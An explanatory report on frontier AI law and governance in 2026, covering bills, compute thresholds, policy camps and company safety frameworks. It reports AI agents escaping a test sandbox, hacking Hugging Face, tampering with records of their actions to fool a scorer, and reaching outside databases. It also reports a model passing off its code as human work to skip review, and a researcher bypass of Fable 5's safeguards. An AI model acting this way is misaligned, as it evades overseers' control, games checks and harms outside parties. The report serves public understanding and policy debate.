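# Frontier AI Law and Corporate Governance: Where the Main Disagreements Lie

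## What is a frontier AI model, and what does governing one involve?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. The best known are OpenAI's models, which run ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude models. Google, Meta and xAI also build them. A single model can write software, summarise a contract and search code for security flaws, so a rule about one use covers only part of what the model can do.

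Developers train a model by having computers process very large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and give customers access only over the internet. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

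Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Lawmakers often use it to pick out frontier models, because a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, draws its line at more than 10^26 operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main authors. That is a hundred trillion trillion. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to get there. (Whether compute is the right thing to count is a dispute of its own.)

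A model's developer is the company that trains it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the model or builds it into a product, such as a bank that puts Claude in its customer-service system. A company can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude and runs the Claude app.

Governing a frontier model means deciding who may train it, use it, sell it and withdraw it, and on what conditions. These questions became much more pressing in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent (a model equipped to carry out long tasks by itself) escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*,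 2026).

### One model, from training to withdrawal

In an ordinary company, managers make daily decisions, a board of directors hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and investors supply money and elect the board. Some frontier developers have altered this arrangement with trusts or a stated public purpose. Either way, the board and investors have mostly indirect power over a particular model. They can replace the decision-makers or refuse to pay for the next training run, but they seldom decide how to respond to a test result.

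A useful case is Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and had to switch off three days later.

Anthropic trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. Further training then turned the raw model into an assistant. Managers decide whether to start or stop a run like this, and in the United States they need no regulator's permission to start one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting a large one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents these as the company's own decisions, with OpenAI setting the conditions for restarting and judging when it had met them.

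Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic saves copies of the model along the way and evaluates several of them, including a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. For one exercise, it recruited six biologists with doctorates, paired each with an expert in using AI models, and gave the teams 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for the expertise they lacked.

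Although six teams are too few to prove much, Anthropic counted the result as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be nearing the company's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches that threshold when it can replace the few world-leading experts needed to create a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but conceded that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

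Someone has to judge ambiguous evidence, and at this stage that person works for the developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both tested Mythos 5. Their findings inform the launch decision, but Anthropic makes it. The US government also tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), under agreements that National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes as voluntary.

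Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily before its release. This use, called internal deployment, carries risks even though no customer is involved, because the model may be working on the company's own code and systems. In one failure that Anthropic recorded, the model tried to pass off its code as a person's work, which would have let the code skip a second review. Managers have the most discretion over internal deployment, because customers have no access and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Some companies require a check before internal use. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether the model keeps to its developers' intentions, which could block internal use.

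A developer can also cancel a model before release without an order from a regulator, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped the launch. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the required standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Mediafax, citing Reuters, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*).

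Anthropic did go ahead, releasing one set of weights in two forms. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic draws up the list of partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and biology and either block them or pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept this split for the next version, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

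Governments have also begun to take part in this stage. Later in June, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described OpenAI as having been "allowed" to begin a limited preview, which is probably accurate even though the process is voluntary.

Public release is also the company's decision, and commercial pressure influences it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted imprecise classifiers, which block some harmless requests, to launch Fable 5 more quickly. Users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic said it lost some goodwill with customers over a new rule that it would keep their data for 30 days. Customers can put pressure on the developer by complaining or switching to a competitor, but they have no say over whether the model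 stays available to anyone else.

The government did have such a say. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using both versions. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific reason. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut off both versions for all users. It later learned that the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws, but this is its own account, and it had the most to lose.

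Anthropic then trained a new classifier against the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day. The two sides had settled the matter by negotiation, and Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

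Courts can rule if a company challenges an order or an injured person sues, but they do not review model releases in advance.

### Laws, company rules and promises

The June directive was legally binding, but the government issued it under its general power over exports because Congress had given it no specific power over the release of AI models. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a fair statutory process for doing so.

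Most of the rules that shaped the model up to that point came from the company itself. Anthropic's main safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Companies can and do revise these frameworks. For example, the threshold for dangerous autonomous behaviour that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5 differs from the one in an earlier version of its policy. A statute can make such frameworks legally binding. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish or face a fine. Companies also bind their customers by contract. Anthropic's terms of service, for instance, forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

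An executive order instructs federal agencies and does not by itself oblige companies to do anything. The order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) explain in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government vetting of new models. The accord that President Trump signed with the heads of leading AI companies in September is also voluntary. A voluntary arrangement can still put pressure on companies when the government has just forced a competitor's model offline. Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a written procedure to replace case-by-case decisions.

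Proposals for binding rules draw on six main instruments:

- Disclosure makes a developer publish information, or report it to a government, about its models, its safety rules and its accidents.
- In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether the developer has done what the law or its own framework requires.
- A licence is a permission that a company must obtain before it acts.
- With an emergency order, a government makes a company stop or restrict something at once, usually for a limited time.
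- Liability means that whoever causes harm has to pay for it afterwards, normally through a court.
- A moratorium halts a whole kind of development until a date passes or someone meets a condition, whereas a ban has no end built in.

The United States does not license frontier models. In May 2026 the White House was considering something close to licensing, which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review. The order that followed in June made the vetting voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would license the private bodies that assess developers, but not the models themselves.

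### The main laws and bills

Several of the federal bills appeared within a few weeks of one another, around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) covers those under consideration in mid-September, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds others under consideration by 18 November.

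| Law, order or bill | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Binding; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted by September 2026 | State law |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Directs federal agencies |
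| Executive order on advanced AI innovation and security | 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of 4 June 2026 | Split into separate bills; none enacted |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July 2026 | Senate bill, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | House bill, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | House bill, not enacted |
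| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced 3 September 2026 | Bill in both houses, not enacted |
| AI Agent Accountability Act; CLAIM Act | Proposed by November 2026 | Not enacted |

Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December his Democratic partner, Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

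## Why do the safety, acceleration and sceptic camps want different rules?

Most people who argue over frontier AI law fall roughly into one of three camps. The safety camp wants binding rules because it thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The acceleration camp thinks slow progress is the greater danger. Sceptics doubt the forecasts of catastrophe, though some want strict rules for other reasons.

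### The safety camp

The safety camp's best-known statement is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement in May 2023. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early research behind today's models, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

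Governments usually regulate a technology after learning from accidents what can go wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this approach would fail with an AI more capable than people, because the first serious mistake could leave nobody able to correct it. Most of the safety camp is less sure of disaster, but even a small chance of permanent loss can justify precautions that would be excessive if people could recover.

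The safety camp also thinks competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A developer that spends six months on extra tests may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI employee who worked on safety there for four years points out that the big companies concede their technology might cause human extinction, yet keep building it, arguing that somebody else would if they didn't. The former employee wants governments to set clearer safety standards. Standards that bind every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful.

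### The acceleration camp

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the case for acceleration in two 2023 essays. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* he argued that slowing AI costs lives, because AI could prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. Regulators can easily overlook these deaths, since nobody can name the people an earlier treatment would have saved. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he predicted much faster economic growth and called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He also warned that established companies would use safety rules to shut out start-ups and open-source developers.

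*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases the security argument on the view that AI's capabilities set it apart from earlier technologies. It concludes that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Some of the safety camp's beliefs about how powerful AI will become can therefore support going faster.

Few in this camp reject every precaution. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, called continuous coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies essential for heading off risks. Others expect market pressure to prevent most of the harm, because companies known for unsafe products should lose business. *Radical Optionality* sees some merit in that argument. But market pressure works better for harms that customers notice than for harms to people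 who never chose the product.

### Two kinds of sceptic

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that the change will take decades. Researchers may invent a better model quickly, but companies then have to build products on it, and people have to reorganise their work around the products. Electric generators made almost no difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

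Safety concerns slow adoption further. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In testing, it had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor had spotted the problem first.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives institutions time to adapt. They want governments to use that time to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their own software. They oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open-weight models, which they call nonproliferation. They argue that a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat such policies, and that in the meantime the policies would leave the market to fewer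 companies.

In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledged a gap in the argument from slow diffusion. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a model, so the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In 2025 the two authors thought automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders. By September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they thought AI agents might soon make cyberattacks widespread and called for urgent action.

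Other sceptics are more concerned with corporate power than with the speed of change, and they may want a great deal of regulation. *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the research group AI Now Institute, argued that promises of superhuman AI distract from the control that large technology companies are already gaining over workers and public institutions. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observed that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage. Someone could accept their argument and oppose a licence for frontier models, but still want strict rules on what the companies do today.

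### The premises that divide them

| Camp | Main fear | Trusts least | Rules it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | An irreversible catastrophe | Developers competing with one another | Binding safety standards, outside checks, a power to stop releases |
| Acceleration | Lost lives and growth, and a Chinese lead | Regulators, and large companies that court them | Few duties on developers, one national standard |
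| Sceptics who favour resilience | Weak defences and concentrated control of AI | Any single point of control | Liability, incident reporting, public money for defences |
| Sceptics focused on present harms | Harm to workers and the public, and corporate power | AI companies | Enforcement against current harms |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and nobody has a precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

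This seems right about the numbers, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because we also know too little to forecast safety with confidence. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that if there is a real possibility of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years, and nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments have reason to build up their ability to respond before they settle on particular restrictions.

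Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of that. They support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on risks, since these help whichever forecast is correct. The disagreement is over restrictions on release. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best private ones by a few months at most, so a restriction gains only a few months, and a government that wants longer must keep tightening it. Someone in the safety camp might value those months highly, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that well-run testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

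The harm from waiting depends partly on whether safety work slows a country down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. If so, a country has less need to choose between safety and a lead over China than Andreessen implies. But Jackson's argument applies better to measures such as stronger cyber defences than to a long halt in training, which would plainly cause delay.

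Disagreements about whom to trust are harder to settle by argument. When the export directive took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, the government did not at first give Anthropic a specific reason. That was a good example for people who distrust official discretion. A month later, OpenAI gave people who distrust developers an even better example.

### The 2026 agent intrusions

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and intended it to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the models with reduced safeguards to learn what they could do.

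OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks found they could leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on its servers, and OpenAI acknowledges that they obtained some private data.

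The agents had little need to steal answers, because within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its hidden strings. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each string, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the whole operation could not have improved their scores.

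OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw unauthorised internet access. The leaders who responded when the package server failed in early July did not know how significant this was. The company rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and the agents set up a new board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

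Anthropic and Meta then disclosed hacking incidents that neither had noticed until OpenAI's became public, according to DT Next. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major developers. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. OpenAI also reported that its agents had accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, after failing at their assigned tasks.

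The Hugging Face case is good evidence that current agents can combine several unknown software flaws, divide up work that nobody told them to share, and carry on after noting in their own reasoning that the work is out of bounds. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. Some agents refused, including one that wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and left the board, but none of those that refused alerted OpenAI.

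The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence about the products that customers use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company also calculated that the monitoring it had in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though in July it wasn't monitoring these tests at all. Both findings are OpenAI's assessments of its own safeguards.

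The case also does not show agents plotting against people in general. Some agents tampered with the records of their actions, but wherever METR found them giving a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. It is unknown whether they would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded that question, as well as how training produced the behaviour. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, though they said the agents were often unreliable.

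### How each camp reads them

The safety camp sees the intrusions as confirmation that developers do not know what their models will refuse to do. The DT Next article raises the question of whether the agents would have taken down a hospital's computers to finish their task. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted OpenAI to release far more detail so that others could learn from the failure (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI later published a long account and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

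Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that talk of machines with their own intentions lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look powerful. She blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) also objects to the word "rogue" as a misleading comparison with people. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, goes further and doubts that OpenAI had restricted its agents from entering outside servers in the later database cases. Higgins may be right about those cases, but at Hugging Face the agents got around OpenAI's controls for keeping them offline.

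Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between these two. They agree with Khlaaf that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they don't think those methods will keep working on more capable agents without much more investment. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. But they think the episode supports their view that warnings arrive gradually, since the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

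People who favour wide access to AI drew a different lesson from Hugging Face's response, which is that a rule that keeps strong models from attackers may also keep them from victims. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* explains that the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train frontier models, then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics* connects the episode to the wider rivalry with China.

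Khlaaf's explanation is compatible with the safety camp's. If ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents, a leading developer failed to take them while testing a model it knew to be good at hacking. That should lower anyone's trust in voluntary caution, whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction.

### Developers, money and regulatory capture

The camps do not divide neatly between industry and its critics, or between the political parties. By September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development of the most powerful systems, which raised widespread suspicion about their motives. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has two Democratic co-chairs and one Republican, and Lau and colleagues report that it aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

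Safety groups do not support every safety bill. The draft Great American AI Act would have made large developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but also suspended some state laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

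Political money also comes from developers and investors on both sides. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes state-by-state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson's group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Rep. Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

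Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. The acceleration camp argues that OpenAI and Anthropic talk up the danger of AI so that government will impose costs that only they can afford. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* adds that a controlled slowdown would partly preserve the leaders' advantage and let them sell existing products instead of paying for risky research, just as both companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Critics of corporate power also worry about capture, but they are more likely to suspect it behind a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

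The incentive is real, but it does not make the warnings false, as Talking Points Memo also accepts, and many people with no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic share them. Lawmakers can also reduce the advantage that regulation gives large companies by exempting smaller ones. The Great American AI Act reserved its framework requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore much weaker against a disclosure duty of this kind than against a licence that every newcomer must obtain before competing.

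## Which models and companies should the law cover?

Industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI models as a separate category, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes. Agreeing on how to identify those models is harder. Lawmakers can measure the computation used in training, test what the finished model can do, or use the company's size or spending.

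Proposals for deciding which models to cover usually start with training compute. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown's CSET, training compute correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. The most compute-intensive models also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

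### The current thresholds

| Law or bill | Training operations | Company size that brings heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 for systemic risk | None |
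| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts both the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model toward the threshold. Those changes include fine-tuning, which adapts a model to particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. If its annual revenue is $500 million or less, it must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework.

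New York originally had a second test, a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then adopted California's definition, and the governor signed the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Illinois uses the same thresholds, but large developers there have until January 2028 to publish a framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

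The EU's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission has broad leeway in applying this standard. None of the American laws has a capability test like this. The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

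Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company must have a model above 10^26 operations to enter any tier, however much it spends. To enter a higher tier, it must pass both the revenue and spending tests. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, and the totals include affiliated companies. Companies in the top tier would need a government-licensed assessor.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to aim for levels that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that. The restriction protects small developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but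 it also prevents the agency from lowering the thresholds if models below them become dangerous.

California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year from January 2027 and may recommend broadening or narrowing them. Under the law, it must favour tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Its recommendations have no effect unless the legislature acts on them.

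### Four invented developers

Suppose all the laws are fully in force, Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act without displacing the state laws, and four companies do business in the EU and all three states.

- Alder trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations. It earned $9 billion last year, and over 36 months it earned $18 billion and spent $40 billion on AI.
- Birch trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but sells very little. It earned $20 million last year, and over 36 months it earned $60 million and spent $4 billion on AI.
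- Cedar trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations that performs as well as Alder's. It earned $900 million last year, and over 36 months it earned $2 billion and spent $3 billion on AI.
- Dogwood downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, then added 2 × 10^25 operations of its own. It earns $10 million a year.

| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
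|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Heavier duties | Systemic-risk duties | Very large tier |
| Birch | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties | Large tier |
| Cedar | No duties | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| Dogwood | Probably no duties | Depends on what it knows about the original model | Probably no duties |

Cedar has enough revenue for the heavier state duties and enough spending for the FRONTIER Act's large tier. It escapes both because its model used slightly too little compute, and its model's performance makes no difference. Birch has the opposite advantage under state law, where low revenue spares it most of the duties even though it has spent billions. (Dogwood's position takes longer to explain, and depends on the rules for modified models below.)

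### How well compute tracks capability

The 10^26 figure also appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Its supporters wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that no research has found that models are especially likely to become dangerous at that level.

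Their best evidence comes from o1, a model from September 2024 that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

The American laws partly deal with this by counting reinforcement learning towards the total, which can determine whether a developer near the threshold is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the initial run once took about 1% of the compute and had grown to between 10% and 20%. If Cedar had left this stage out of its 8 × 10^25, and the stage took 20% of the true total, the total would be exactly 10^26, and any more compute would make Cedar a frontier developer.

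Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning does not make total training compute a reliable measure of capability if reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation than the initial training run does. The thresholds also exclude the compute a model uses to answer a question, though models like o1 generally do better with more of it. A customer who pays for longer reasoning can therefore get better results from a model whose legal status stays the same.

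As algorithms improve, models with a given capability can gradually fall below the compute threshold. Suppose the compute needed for that capability halves every year. A model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 next year, which no longer exceeds the threshold. The leading developers would probably still be covered because they would be training larger models, so the threshold would still work if the law is meant to monitor the newest capabilities. But if the law is meant to control a fixed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, more and more developers could create that danger without being covered. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day need further legislation.

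Distillation widens the gap. A developer distils a model by training another, usually smaller one on its output, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The American definitions count the compute used to train the smaller model but do not mention the compute used to produce its training data. Alder remains a frontier developer if it distils its own model, because it trained the original, but a rival that distils Alder's model by collecting its answers over the internet may have no duties.

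Developers also have to decide whether to count failed runs restarted from an earlier copy, and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will answer these questions differently, so the same model could fall under one state's law but not another's. A developer near the threshold would have an incentive to choose the method that keeps it below.

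But the evidence against compute is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's small models show that a threshold can miss a capable model, but not that it misses a leading company, since OpenAI could easily be a frontier developer because of a larger model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether even the full-size o1 and o3 exceeded 10^26, and these examples are now about two years old. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators would lose advance warning if enormous initial training runs stopped being the main source of progress. Such runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can see which companies are preparing them and roughly predict what the resulting models will be able to do. For now, compute seems a decent way to find the few biggest developers, but a poor way to judge whether a model just below the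 threshold is safe.

### Testing capability directly

Lawmakers care about capability, and Cedar's case shows why they might want the law to test for it, but the tests are still poor. A court would struggle to decide a developer's legal status on evidence like Anthropic's exercise with six biologists. Dangerous properties may also emerge partway through training, before there is a finished model to test.

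Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under the law. This could do real damage because the public currently relies on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. The EU's test avoids some of the problem because the Commission can compare a model with its rivals without waiting for the developer to report a danger. But a developer can't be sure in advance how the Commission will judge its model.

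### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug's risk changes little after it leaves the factory.

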